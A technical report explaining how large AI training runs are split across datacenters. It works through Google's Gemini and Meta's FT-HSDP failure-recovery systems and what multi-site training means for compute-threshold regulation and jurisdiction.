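# Training one AI model across several datacenters, and what that does to compute rules and legal jurisdiction

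## How one training run is divided among machines and sites

A large language model is a neural network whose parameters are numbers, often hundreds of billions of them. Training adjusts these numbers little by little until the model predicts text well. A training run is all the computation that produces one such model. Developers do this computation on specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), installed by the thousand in datacenters.

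Until recently, one datacenter was enough to train a model, but the largest runs no longer fit in one. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), describing training at Meta in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, treat it as inevitable that a cluster of more than 100,000 GPUs will span several buildings. Microsoft has gone further and linked campuses in different US states. Dividing a run among sites raises legal questions as well as technical ones, because some rules depend on the capacity of a single datacenter, some on the total computing used to train a model, and others on the company or country involved.

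In this report, a site is one datacenter campus, which may hold several buildings, and a region is a wider area that may hold several sites. In a split run, the developer divides the computing for one training run among two or more sites, cloud providers or countries.

### One training step

Even a modest model needs more than one chip for training. At two bytes each, 100 billion parameters take up 200 gigabytes, and training typically needs four to ten times that much memory, according to *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the network traffic of training. One chip would also be too slow. The tutorial gives a rough estimate of more than three years for one GPU to train a model of 1.3 billion parameters on a trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

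Training proceeds in steps, each using one batch of text, usually one million to ten million tokens. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, used batches of about 3.2 million tokens, roughly the amount of text in 26 copies of Dante's *Divine Comedy*.

Avesani and colleagues work through a small case in which eight GPUs train a model the size of GPT-2, with 128 million parameters. Each GPU holds a full copy of the model, called a replica. The batch for each step contains 524,288 tokens, so each GPU receives 65,536. It runs its share through the model's layers and compares the predictions with the tokens that actually come next. Then it works backwards through the layers and calculates, for each parameter, how the error would change if that parameter changed slightly. The resulting list of numbers is the gradient.

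Because the eight GPUs process different text, they compute different gradients. An exchange called an all-reduce adds these together and returns the same sum to every GPU. Each GPU then makes the same change to its parameters, so the replicas are identical when the next step begins.

The all-reduce is the part that matters most for distance. A gradient has one number per parameter, so here it occupies about 256 megabytes. If every GPU sent its whole gradient to the seven others, each would send almost 1.8 gigabytes. A ring all-reduce avoids this. It cuts the gradient into eight pieces, passes the pieces round a ring of GPUs that add their own numbers as they go, and then passes the finished sums round once more. With *p* participants and a gradient of size *M*, each participant sends

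2 × (*p* − 1)/*p* × *M*

which comes to 448 megabytes in this case and never exceeds 2*M*, however many GPUs join. The price is a longer sequence of rounds, 2(*p* − 1) of them, or 14 here. A tree-shaped exchange needs only about six, so engineers tend to prefer it for small messages, where the delay of each round counts for more than the volume.

### Data, pipeline and tensor parallelism

Running several replicas on different data, as just described, is called data parallelism. On its own, this works only if a replica fits on one chip. Large models do not fit, so developers also divide each replica among many chips, in two main ways. Pipeline parallelism gives each chip a group of consecutive layers, and each chip passes its intermediate results to the next. Tensor parallelism divides the arithmetic inside every layer, so several chips calculate parts of the same layer at once and must combine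 their results before any can continue.

The three differ in how often the chips have to exchange data. The figures below come from Avesani and colleagues' example of a GPT-2-sized model, multiplied to cover a full training step. When eight GPUs share one copy of the model, they process the batch in 16 portions, each as large as their memory allows.

| Method | What the chips exchange | How often | In one step of the example |
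|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | Gradients, one number per parameter | Once per step | One all-reduce of 256 MB |
| Pipeline parallelism | Results passing between neighbouring groups of layers | Twice per portion at each boundary | 32 transfers of 50 MB at each boundary |
| Tensor parallelism | Results inside each layer | Four times per layer per portion | 768 all-reduces of 50 MB |

During the first half of the tensor-parallel calculation, the chips must perform an all-reduce every 1.5 milliseconds. A signal in optical fibre travels only about 300 kilometres in that time. Over that distance, the chips would be idle at least half the time even if the link had unlimited capacity. Data-parallel exchanges are much less frequent. In Meta's tests with about 98,000 GPUs, an ordinary step took about 20 seconds. Developers therefore usually use data parallelism to spread training between sites.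 However, each exchange involves a lot of data, because the gradient grows with the model. At two bytes per number, a model with 100 billion parameters has a gradient of 200 gigabytes.

*CrossPipe* (2025), a study of training across datacenters, likewise finds tensor parallelism a poor fit for long links. It finds the same of expert parallelism, which places the specialised sub-networks of some models on different chips and moves large, irregular amounts of data at every layer. Pipeline parallelism is less clearly unsuitable. *GeoPipe* (2025) argues for stretching it between datacenters because its transfers are predictable and fairly infrequent, and run only between neighbours. But long links introduce idle time, and much of the paper concerns schedules that absorb it. In a simulation for *GeoTrain* (2026), planning software divided a model between two sites when the basic delay between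 them was 10 milliseconds or less, and used a single site at 100 milliseconds.

### Fast links inside, slow links outside

Bandwidth and latency limit how quickly a link can deliver data. Bandwidth is the amount of data the link can carry per second. The 200-gigabyte gradient would take 4 seconds to send at 400 gigabits per second and 160 seconds at 10 gigabits per second. Latency is the time a signal takes to arrive, however little data it carries. In fibre it is about five microseconds per kilometre, and adding more cables does not reduce it.

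Bandwidth falls and latency rises at each level of the network, from rack to zone to building. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model trained on 6,144 NVIDIA GPUs, gives typical current speeds. Inside a rack of 72 GPUs, each GPU can exchange 1.8 terabytes per second, counting both directions. Between racks it has 400 gigabits per second in each direction, about one eighteenth of the speed inside the rack. Salpekar and colleagues report that at Meta, the delay between two GPUs in different racks of the same zone is 7 times as long as between two in the same rack. It is 15 times as long between zones and 30 times as long between buildings.

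Developers therefore nest the methods. Tensor parallelism requires constant exchanges, so they keep it within a server or rack. They place pipeline stages close to one another and use data parallelism across the longest distances. Meta keeps all of a replica's GPUs within one zone or building, so that only the gradient exchange between replicas has to cross between buildings.

The all-reduce can follow the same plan. *Avoiding Cross-Datacenter Collective Congestion via Disaggregated Buffering* (2026) describes a two-level version in which the chips at each site first combine their gradients locally, then the sites make a smaller exchange with each other. The long link carries much less data this way, but the step still cannot finish until that exchange is done, and packets lost on the link directly lengthen the step.

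All of this assumes synchronous training, in which all replicas combine their updates at every step before continuing. One slow link or chip can therefore leave all the other GPUs waiting. In low-communication training, replicas work alone for many steps or exchange only parts of the model at a time, so much slower links suffice. The best-known method is DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind has used to train a model across four regions over ordinary links.

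### Why developers spread a run, and why they would rather not

Electricity is the main reason to divide a training run among sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) puts the largest runs of the time well above 100 megawatts and cites projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. The research group Epoch AI estimates in its directory of datacenters that Microsoft's Fairwater site near Atlanta has 636 megawatts for its computing equipment. Few places can supply several gigawatts to one customer. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (late 2025) quotes the head of NextEra, the largest US utility, who thought one gigawatt was feasible at some sites but said five would "take some work".

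A second obstacle is the wait for a grid connection, which Epoch AI found took over 55 months for requests of 200 megawatts or more. Utilities are also wary of building lines and substations for one very large customer, which might go bankrupt or lose interest and would be harder to replace than several smaller customers in different grid regions. Some power plants stand idle most of the year, but each has only a few hundred megawatts to spare, so they suit a developer willing to build beside several of them.

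US regulators have tried to speed up grid connections for datacenters, with little success so far. In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission found that major grid operators' rules for large new customers appeared inadequate for datacenters (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*). The operators filed their proposals in November. PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, wants to study new datacenters and new power plants together in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). Late that month, *Data centers aren't getting the federal fast lane they hoped for* (Allsup, 2026) described the rules as more fractured than ever.

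Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* cites land as well as power as reasons why spreading the work is attractive and "at this point necessary". Microsoft was announcing a network built for that purpose, so its claim of necessity deserves some caution. However, an outside report, SemiAnalysis' *Multi-Datacenter Training*, had already argued in 2024 that construction times, permits and power were bringing training at a single site to its limit.

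Training has become easier to spread across sites because developers now follow the initial training on text with long periods of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a score for each attempt guides the updates. Most of the chips in this phase produce attempts and take no part in the gradient exchange. The *Beam Model Technical Report* reports 3.9 to 5.4 GPUs producing attempts for each GPU that updates the model. That model attempted its tasks in isolated software environments that ran on more than 20 clusters, in two companies' clouds and four regions. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) says the company designed its network to divide several kinds of training work among sites, not only one huge synchronous job.

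Still, a developer that can get a large enough campus will generally choose it over several sites. Each long link can fail, and failures are already frequent. Salpekar and colleagues estimate one every 18 minutes at 100,000 GPUs because there are so many parts. The software for scheduling the work and for saving and restoring the model's state also becomes more complicated. A developer with several sites needs permits for each and has to deal with each local community. Martucci (2026), in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*, lists local opposition and shortages of skilled labour and equipment among the threats even to big technology companies' projects. Epoch AI adds that a single campus is the safer choice if training methods change, because any method that works across distant sites also works on one campus, but the reverse is not true.

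In the second half of 2025, Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* guessed that training at a single site would remain the norm for two more years, because individual datacenters were growing fast enough to allow it, but said this was far from clear.

### Distributed and decentralised training

Kryś and colleagues distinguish distributed training from decentralised training, which policy debates often confuse. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates a run across several physically distant pools of chips; their example is OpenAI's GPT-4.5. In decentralised training, many contributors supply the chips and no central body coordinates them. The nearest example is INTELLECT-1, a model of about 10 billion parameters that the startup Prime Intellect trained over the internet on several continents. Kryś and colleagues note, however, that no project had yet removed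 central control altogether.

Distributed and fully decentralised training use overlapping technical methods, but their legal positions differ a good deal. A distributed run has an identifiable company behind it, with contracts, premises and records, while a fully decentralised one might have nobody whom a regulator could order to stop. The cases that follow concern distributed training. Usage varies, and Epoch AI writes "decentralized" for what Kryś and colleagues call "distributed".

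### Measuring computing, and three kinds of rule

Laws that refer to computing power use two similar-looking units. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, and the total number of FLOP measures the size of a training run. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures the speed of a machine or cluster. Epoch AI estimates that the cluster behind GPT-4 had a top speed of about 7.5 × 10^18 FLOP/s. At that speed, it would take about five months to perform 10^26 FLOP, a threshold that US lawmakers have used. At 30 per cent of that speed, which Epoch AI assumes for a real run, it would take about 17 months. Even specialists confuse the two units. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the 10^26 threshold of a Californian bill in operations "per second", although the bill counted total operations.

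If a developer divides a training run equally between two sites, each site needs only half the computing speed, but the run's total number of operations stays the same.

A facility-based threshold depends on how fast a datacenter or cluster can compute. President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) set one for clusters within a single datacenter.

A model-based threshold depends on the total computing used to train a model, wherever the chips were. The same order also had a threshold of this type, as does the EU's AI Act. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* notes that the order called the models it covered "dual-use foundation models", while the Act calls them "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes training compute as relatively easy to define, measure and verify,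 but insufficient as the only test in the long run. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who are more sceptical, ask whether the count should include the computing used to produce artificial training data or to repeat work after a crash, and they expect jurisdictions to answer differently.

They prefer a developer-based rule, which applies to the company that trains the model. They suggest basing the trigger on the company's yearly spending on AI research or on computing, so the location of the chips would not matter. Legislators often combine the approaches by covering a company once it trains a model using more than a set number of FLOP, with duties that extend to how it manages risk as an organisation.

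## Google: Gemini models trained across several datacenters

Google has trained large models in several datacenters at once since at least 2023. It has published a good deal about how it divides the work but very little about where the work is done. The company designs its own training chips, Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), and installs them in groups called pods, each with a fast internal network. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) shows that pods grew from 256 chips in 2017 to 9,216 in 2025. The largest Gemini models have still needed several pods.

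### Gemini 1.0 Ultra

Google announced Gemini, its family of AI models, in December 2023. It had trained its previous flagship, PaLM 2, in a single facility. *Gemini* (Gemini Team, 2023) reports that Google trained Gemini Ultra, the largest of the new models, on a large fleet of TPU v4 chips in multiple datacenters. The chips were grouped into "SuperPods" of 4,096. Google divided each copy of the model among chips within a single SuperPod, which is called model parallelism, and used synchronous data parallelism between SuperPods. The paper says Google's network had enough bandwidth and low enough latency for this, but gives no figures for either.

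Google trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Gemma, a smaller model that it released openly, on 16 pods of 256 chips each. According to *Gemma* (2024), each copy of the model was divided among 16 chips, so a pod held 16 replicas and the whole run had 256. The pods combined their gradients over the datacenter network, while all other communication stayed on the faster links inside each pod.

A week after the launch, Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, told the trade publication DCD that Google had trained Ultra across multiple sites, with multiple clusters within them. "Multiple datacenters" could otherwise have meant several buildings on one campus, which would count as a single site. Kurian said Google did not disclose how many locations there were.

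Kurian's reasons for spreading the work were space, power, and resilience in case one side of the system had a power problem. But long links can fail too, and spreading a run makes it more resilient only if the software can carry on without the part that failed.

### Pathways and recovery from failures

Software called Pathways coordinates the pods. A single Python program directs every chip in the run, whichever datacenter it is in, and tracks the state of the whole system. Engineers can use it to monitor training, find slow machines and trace errors. A compiler, which turns the model's code into instructions for the chips, schedules the exchanges between pods to overlap with the arithmetic as much as possible. Because control is centralized, Google should not have to combine separate records from each site to calculate total computing for rules that count it.

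Developers of large models have usually guarded against failures during training by saving the model's parameters to storage at intervals. After a failure, the chips reload the last saved version and repeat the work done since. The Gemini team found this too slow for Ultra, so it kept spare copies of the model's state in memory and restored the state from an intact copy after a failure. This raised "goodput", the share of elapsed time spent computing useful new steps, from 85 to 97 per cent for Google's largest training job.

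Google trained Gemini 2.5 on several pods of 8,960 TPU v5p chips, again in multiple datacenters and with synchronous data parallelism. Hardware failures interrupted the run several times an hour. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a method for handling them called slice-granularity elasticity. A slice is a group of chips that the system assigns to a job as a unit. In TPU v4 pods, slices ranged from 64 chips, which fit in one rack, to 2,048. Without elasticity, a failure in one slice held up the run for ten minutes or more while the system found healthy machines to replace it. Elasticity lets the system drop the failed slice and rearrange the job within tens of seconds, then continue training on the other slices at about 97 per cent of normal speed until the failed one recovers. Data parallelism makes this possible because the surviving replicas hold the same parameters as the lost ones.

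If there were four interruptions an hour, waiting ten minutes after each would waste 40 minutes of every hour, while waiting 30 seconds would waste two. In the real run, the chips spent 93.4 per cent of the time computing. About half of the remaining time, or two minutes in every hour, went on rearranging slices, and the other half was lost to rare cases in which elasticity failed.

Jouppi and colleagues report a goodput of 93 per cent for Gemini 2.5 and 97 per cent for the smaller Gemini 1.0 run, but the two figures may not be quite comparable. About 4.5 per cent of the steps computed for Gemini 2.5 were repeats or rollbacks while engineers investigated problems. Excluding these lowers the share of time spent on useful new steps to about 89 per cent.

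Neither percentage shows how much the distance between datacenters slowed training. The breakdown for Gemini 2.5 attributes all the lost time to failures, and Google has not published how long an ordinary step took or how much faster it would have been on one campus. The published description of elasticity also concerns local failures. Kurian's remark about power suggests that a run could keep going after losing a whole site, but that would be harder, and Google has given no results for it.

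In silent data corruption, a chip keeps running but returns a wrong number without raising an error. This is especially disruptive in a synchronous run, because the all-reduce mixes the bad gradient into every replica at every site within the same step. The Gemini 1.0 team expected such an event to affect training every week or two. For Gemini 2.5, the system immediately repeated any step with suspicious measurements and compared the results chip by chip. It repeated about 0.25 per cent of steps, and 6 per cent of those repeats involved real hardware corruption, or roughly one step in 6,700 overall. The system could usually identify a faulty chip within minutes, while earlier large runs had sometimes needed hours.

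### How far apart the datacenters were

Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, came closest to describing the distances between the datacenters in a February 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He said that Google's largest training runs used many pods in multiple metropolitan areas, "fully synchronously". He thought the company had already disclosed the use of several metropolitan areas in its technical report on Gemini 1.5, released in 2024.

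Dean said the connections between these areas had fairly long latency but high bandwidth. This worked because a training step for a large model usually takes at least a few seconds, so a delay of 50 milliseconds between datacenters hardly matters. Noam Shazeer, a Google colleague in the same interview, added that bandwidth does matter, because the datacenters have to exchange their gradients and parameters within about the time of one step.

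A rough calculation supports them both, assuming two sites, three-second steps and a model with 100 billion parameters, whose gradient is 200 gigabytes. A ring all-reduce between two participants needs two rounds, so a delay of 50 milliseconds adds a tenth of a second, or about 3 per cent, to each step, and the chips can do other work during some of that time. But each site also has to send 200 gigabytes within three seconds, so the link must carry about 530 gigabits per second in each direction. A larger model would need proportionally more.

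A few months earlier, SemiAnalysis had calculated that a signal takes 43.2 milliseconds to cross the United States by fibre and return, and thought this delay would be hard to overcome in standard synchronous training. Dean's account deserves more weight because it describes a system already in use, but it applies only to data parallelism.

Dean expected larger runs to need looser coordination. In the early years of Google Brain, the company's former AI research group, machines sent updates to a central system without waiting for one another. Shazeer was glad to give this up, because an experiment's result could depend on what other programs were running on the same machines. Google has since returned to the idea in a different form, called Decoupled DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind (2026) used for its training run across four regions.

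Dean's description of multiple metropolitan areas is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's description of Gemini 2.5, which says the model's datacenter buildings were "nearby". A footnote shows that Epoch AI inferred this. It guessed from the date of the model's announcement that training took between 5 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^26 FLOP. It then assumed that training ran for 100 days at 30 per cent of the chips' top speed, which would require 2 to 20 pods. It suspected that these were in two to four buildings close together, perhaps all on Google's campus at New Albany, Ohio.

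Epoch AI's figure for the speed of each chip looks too high. It uses 918 trillion FLOP/s at 8-bit precision, while Jouppi and colleagues list 459 trillion for the same chip. With Google's figure, Epoch AI's method gives about 5 to 47 pods, or 42,000 to 420,000 chips. Under Epoch AI's power assumptions, the top of that range would draw more than 400 megawatts. At the lower end, the model could still have been trained in a few neighbouring buildings, but the case for this is weaker than the word "nearby" suggests.

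Both descriptions may also be partly right. SemiAnalysis mapped Google's main clusters of datacenters in 2024. It found three sites about 15 miles (24 kilometres) from one another around Council Bluffs, Iowa, and Omaha, Nebraska, a fourth about 50 miles (80 kilometres) away in Lincoln, Nebraska, and three more campuses around Columbus, Ohio. Omaha and Lincoln are separate metropolitan areas, but a signal could travel between them in less than half a millisecond. A training run across Omaha and Lincoln would fit Dean's "multiple metro areas" and, loosely, Epoch AI's "nearby". It would not fit Dean's remark about fairly long latency, which suggests sites farther apart. SemiAnalysis also did not link any of these campuses to a particular Gemini model.

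Google has not disclosed the number of sites or the distances between them for either Gemini Ultra or Gemini 2.5. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* made the same observation in March 2025 about the first Gemini model. The missing details also matter legally, because even a run over a very short distance could take place in two US states. Council Bluffs and Omaha, for example, face each other across a state border. Outsiders cannot tell from Google's publications whether any Gemini run crossed state lines.

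### Virgo, Jupiter and the million-chip cluster

In April 2026 Google announced a new generation of chips, including the TPU 8t for training, and a network to go with them. *Introducing Virgo Network, Google's scale-out AI data center fabric* (Siman-Tov and Singh, 2026) divides the network into three layers. The sizes below come from that post and two others Google published the same day, *What's next in Google AI infrastructure* (Vahdat and Lohmeyer, 2026) and *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026).

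| Network | What it connects | Largest size Google gives |
|---|---|---|
| Inter-chip interconnect | Chips within a pod | 9,600 chips |
| Virgo | Pods within a datacenter | 134,000 chips |
| Jupiter | Chips with storage, and sites with one another | More than 1 million chips |

Virgo, the new part, links about 14 full pods so that any two can exchange data at high speed. Up to 47 petabits (47 million gigabits) per second can pass between one half of the network and the other. DCD described Jupiter, the older part, as central to training Gemini Ultra. In the new design, Jupiter carries data between the chips and storage, and connects different sites for very large training runs. A cluster of a million chips would need about eight datacenters of the largest size that Virgo supports.

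Google rates each TPU 8t at 12.6 × 10^15 FLOP/s in 4-bit arithmetic, the chip's fastest and least precise format. At 30 per cent of that speed, a cluster of a million chips would perform 10^26 FLOP in a little over seven hours. The GPT-4 cluster would take about 17 months, although that estimate assumes more precise arithmetic.

Vahdat and Lohmeyer write that Google "can connect" more than a million chips across multiple sites, and Gupta and Mugazambi write that it can now scale to that number in a single training cluster. These are claims about capacity, and neither post names a model trained this way or reports how efficiently the sites worked together. The figure of 47 petabits per second applies inside one datacenter, and Google gave no equivalent figure for the links between sites. Siman-Tov and Singh come closest to describing actual use, writing that Jupiter "is also used" for large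 runs across sites, but they do not identify any of these runs.

Vahdat and Lohmeyer also write of turning "globally distributed infrastructure" into one supercomputer. The phrase comes from a product announcement and isn't evidence that Google has trained a model in several countries, which would raise difficult questions of jurisdiction. Google plans to rent the TPU 8t to cloud customers, and it offers a version of the network for up to 960,000 NVIDIA GPUs across multiple sites. In a split run, one company could therefore operate the datacenters while another develops the model.

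Google's documents about recent models are less informative than its early reports. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) names TPUs as the hardware and Pathways as part of the software, but does not give the number of chips or mention datacenters or sites. When Jouppi and colleagues reviewed Google's training systems in June 2026, their example of a run in several datacenters was still Gemini 2.5.

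## Meta: one training network across several buildings

Meta, which owns Facebook and develops the Llama and Muse models, has disclosed much more than Google about the network between its buildings. Salpekar and colleagues give the fullest account. They used about 98,000 GPUs in four buildings to test a new way of recovering from failures. The buildings were close together, so the test reveals more about the problems of size than of distance.

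### Racks, zones and buildings

In Meta's network, one layer of switches connects the GPUs in a rack, a second connects the racks in a zone, and a third connects the zones in a building. The top-layer switches in each building link directly to those in every other building, an arrangement called a full mesh, so Meta can add buildings one at a time.

The GPUs in a zone can together send 2.8 times as much data as the links leaving it can carry, a ratio written as 1:2.8. The same ratio applies between buildings, so bandwidth is no more limited between buildings than between zones, but the delay is twice as long. An earlier paper on this network, *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* by Si, Balaji and colleagues (2025), gives a ratio of 1:7 between zones for the previous network, on which Meta trained Llama 3.

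In the test, each replica had 8,192 GPUs, and only the all-reduce crossed between buildings. Each GPU has a numbered position in its replica and exchanges gradients only with the GPUs in the same position in the other replicas. With 12 replicas, this makes 8,192 rings of 12 GPUs. A two-trillion-parameter model's gradient would take up 4 terabytes at two bytes per number, but each GPU would handle only about 490 megabytes of it. Meta chose rings because each GPU then sends to just one neighbour and receives from another, which limits congestion on the links between zones and buildings.

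### Why failures become the limit

Meta restarted the whole run after each failure on a job with about 32,000 GPUs, and the job still spent 95 to 97 per cent of its time on useful training. GPU memory faults were the most common cause of interruptions, at 23 per cent.

With 100,000 GPUs, failures are more frequent and restarts take longer. Finding replacement machines can take up to five minutes, though keeping some on standby makes this much faster. Rebuilding the connections between GPUs took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000. The first training step after a restart can take several minutes, compared with 20 seconds for an ordinary one, because the software has to compile code and load data. Salpekar and colleagues found that a full restart took up to 10 minutes and put the time between failures at 18 minutes. A 10-minute restart would leave only 8 minutes in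 every 18, or 44 per cent, for useful training.

The 18-minute figure is less certain than the 10-minute one. Salpekar and colleagues call it an estimate in one passage and production data in another. It is also hard to reconcile with the 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day that they recorded for the 32,000-GPU job. At that rate, with eight GPUs per server, a 100,000-GPU job would have one interruption every 50 minutes.

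Two other Meta runs fall in between. *FailBench* (2026), a study of recovery methods, cites more than 400 interruptions in 54 days for the largest Llama 3 model, which Meta trained on about 16,000 GPUs. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) reports about 47,000 GPU-hours between interruptions for Muse Wonder, a family of models released in October 2026. The table converts all four rates to a run with 100,000 GPUs.

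| Source of the failure rate | Time between failures | Useful time with 10-minute restarts |
|---|---|---|
| Salpekar and colleagues' figure for 100,000 GPUs | 18 minutes | 44% |
| Muse Wonder | 28 minutes | 64% |
| Largest Llama 3 model | 31 minutes | 68% |
| Meta's 32,000-GPU job | 50 minutes | 80% |

The hardware differed between these runs, and Meta may not have counted interruptions the same way each time. But even at the lowest interruption rate, full restarts would waste a fifth of the time on a very expensive cluster.

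### Restarting only one replica

Meta's remedy is fault-tolerant hybrid-sharded data parallelism, or FT-HSDP. Sharding means dividing a model's parameters, and the training algorithm's records about them, among many GPUs so that no GPU has to store everything. Si and colleagues explain that Meta previously sharded the model across the whole run. This saves memory but leaves no spare copy, so losing one machine means losing part of the model. In the hybrid version, Meta shards the model only within each replica, so a run with 12 replicas has 12 complete copies. If a machine fails, 11 copies remain complete.

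Smaller replicas would reduce the loss from each failure, but every replica needs enough memory for the complete state. Meta has settled on 10 to 20 replicas.

The software treats a GPU as failed if an exchange with it stalls for 60 seconds, about the length of three steps. The surviving replicas then drop the replica containing that GPU from the all-reduce. Only some of them may have already received the full gradient sum for the current step, so each replica checks whether all its GPUs have it. If they do, the replica updates its parameters and continues. Otherwise it discards its gradients and retries the step.

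Standard software for exchanging data between GPUs fixes the list of participants at the start, so it cannot easily drop one. Meta wrote its own all-reduce, in which ordinary processors (CPUs) manage the list and the GPUs handle the data. In tests between zones, it ran at 40 to 45 gigabytes per second, about as fast as the standard software.

While the other replicas continue training, the failed one gets replacement machines and restarts. It then has to catch up with replicas that are still moving ahead. Suppose three replicas are about to begin step 100 and the returning one stopped at step 96. It does not repeat the missing steps. Instead, it copies the state that the others reached after step 99, while they calculate their gradients for step 100. The returning replica has no gradient of its own for this step, so it contributes a list of zeros:

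*g*₁ + *g*₂ + *g*₃ + 0 = *g*₁ + *g*₂ + *g*₃

The zeros leave the sum unchanged, and the all-reduce delivers that sum to all four replicas. The replicas start from the same state and apply the same update, so they are identical after step 100. The returning replica resumes processing new data at step 101.

This works without a pause only if the copying takes less time than a step. The returning GPUs therefore copy directly from the memory of healthy machines, with the load spread among them, rather than from remote storage. The copies also bypass the GPUs' fast network, so they do not slow the training traffic. Meta still saves the state to storage every 100 steps in case the whole system has to restart.

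Google's method for Gemini 2.5 also continues training without the failed part, but Google has published much less about how it works.

### The test on 98,000 GPUs

Salpekar and colleagues trained a model with several trillion parameters on 12 replicas in four buildings. While all the machines were working, each GPU performed about 450 trillion FLOP/s, the same as without the new system's protection. At that speed, the cluster would perform 10^26 FLOP in about 26 days without interruptions. It would need 33 days if 80 per cent of the time were useful and 60 days if only 44 per cent were.

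The researchers then deliberately stopped one replica. The other 11 took about three minutes to detect the failure, deal with it and repeat the step, which was twice as long as expected. Equipment that prevents sudden changes in power use added 45 seconds, and a software bug added another 45. When the failed replica returned, it held up the others for about 100 seconds, partly because its first step was slow.

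Meta's headline result is that the total stall fell from 10 minutes to 3. If a failure occurs every 18 minutes and a replica takes 10 minutes to repair, the run stands still for 3 minutes, continues with 11 of its 12 replicas for 7, and has all 12 for the remaining 8:

(8 + 7 × 11/12) / 18 = 80 per cent

The published formula has 11/18 in place of 11/12, which would give 68 per cent, but this is evidently a misprint. A more serious problem is that the measured stalls add up to about 4 minutes 40 seconds, and fall to roughly three minutes only after subtracting the 90 seconds lost to the power equipment and the bug. Meta has since fixed the bug and found a solution to the power problem, but Salpekar and colleagues had not yet repeated the test at full scale. With the measured stalls, the same calculation gives about 72 per cent, which is still far better than 44 per cent but comes from a single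 short experiment.

Researchers outside Meta agree that restarts are a serious problem at this size. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SPARe*, find that restarts can take up most of the training time above 100,000 GPUs. They propose giving several groups of machines overlapping work, so that others can cover for a group that fails. This requires two to three times as much computing, and they tested it only in simulation. Google DeepMind also relied on simulation to study failures at larger scales for its own low-communication method. *FailBench* noted in October 2026 that no published study had compared the main recovery methods on one cluster with the same failures. Meta's improvement can therefore be judged only against its own earlier system.

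### Does dropping replicas harm the model?

When a replica drops out, the remaining ones process less data in each step, so the gradient becomes noisier. Salpekar and colleagues could not afford to train a full-size model twice to see whether this matters, so they trained small mixture-of-experts models on 256 GPUs. These models send each token through only a few of their specialised sub-networks, called experts. They had 16 experts and used three billion parameters for each token.

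Each model trained on 500 billion tokens, and the researchers began stopping replicas after 200 billion. In the harshest setting they describe, three replicas failed together twice in every 11,000 steps and stayed offline for 4,000 steps each time. The researchers tracked the training error and the models' results on separate sets of code, mathematics, reasoning and general text. Performance fluctuated for a while after failures, but by the end they could not distinguish these models from one trained without failures. Scaling the size of the updates by the square root of the share of working replicas smoothed out the fluctuations.

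It is uncertain whether this holds for a model with several trillion parameters. Salpekar and colleagues acknowledge the doubt but point out that developers routinely choose training settings in small experiments, because hardly anyone can afford comparisons at full scale. Failures would also be more frequent in a full-size run. At one failure every 18 minutes and 20 seconds per step, it would have about 200 failures in 11,000 steps, compared with two in the small test. The small test is therefore better evidence about long absences than about replicas that leave and return dozens of times a day for months. The full-scale test went as expected but was too short to settle the question.

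### Which models, and how near the buildings were

Salpekar and colleagues do not name the model in their test. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026), a study by Meta and Harvard, reports that Meta trained Llama 4 across buildings on more than 100,000 GPUs. However, the production system it describes shards the model across buildings, without a complete copy in each replica. GPUs must therefore fetch parameters from other buildings as well as exchange gradients, and 11.3 per cent of all network traffic passed between buildings. Llama 4 is good evidence that Meta trains models across buildings, but not that it used FT-HSDP to do so.

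Salpekar and colleagues call the buildings "nearby" and give no distances. Li and colleagues put the delay between buildings in Meta's 100,000-GPU system at the lower end of a range that starts at 50 microseconds. Light travels about 10 kilometres through fibre in that time, and switches account for some of the delay, so the cables may well have been shorter than that.

The test probably ran on a cluster of 129,000 NVIDIA H100 GPUs that Meta built by emptying five production datacenters in a single location (Meta, 2025). The test used the same type of chip, and its 98,000 GPUs in four buildings and the cluster's 129,000 in five both come to about 25,000 per building. Converge Digest, a trade publication, reported that the five datacenters were side by side and that Meta dug new trenches for fibre between them.

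If so, the test ran at one site and was not a split run. But Meta calls each of these buildings a datacenter, so a legal threshold for computing capacity in "a single datacenter" could apply to the whole cluster or to each of its five parts separately, depending on how the law defines the term.

Meta trained a more recent model, Muse Wonder, on the first phase of Prometheus, a cluster in New Albany, Ohio, that now has hundreds of thousands of GPUs in several connected buildings. Meta's Lee and colleagues report that over 85 per cent of the time was productive in the initial training phase and over 90 per cent in reinforcement learning. They do not say how many GPUs the run used or whether it used FT-HSDP. Meta's 2025 account of the project also mentions neighbouring colocation facilities, where companies rent space in a datacenter that somebody else runs, so even a cluster in one town may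 involve more than one datacenter operator.

### Plans for longer links

Meta is preparing to train across greater distances. Meta's *10X Backbone* (2025) describes applying designs from the company's long-distance network to AI clusters that extend between datacenters. Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) gives capacities of 16 to 48 petabits per second between each pair of regions. These regions may be close together, because Meta normally uses "region" for a group of buildings in one location, and a Meta recruitment page (2026) calls Prometheus a "multi-region" campus in Ohio.

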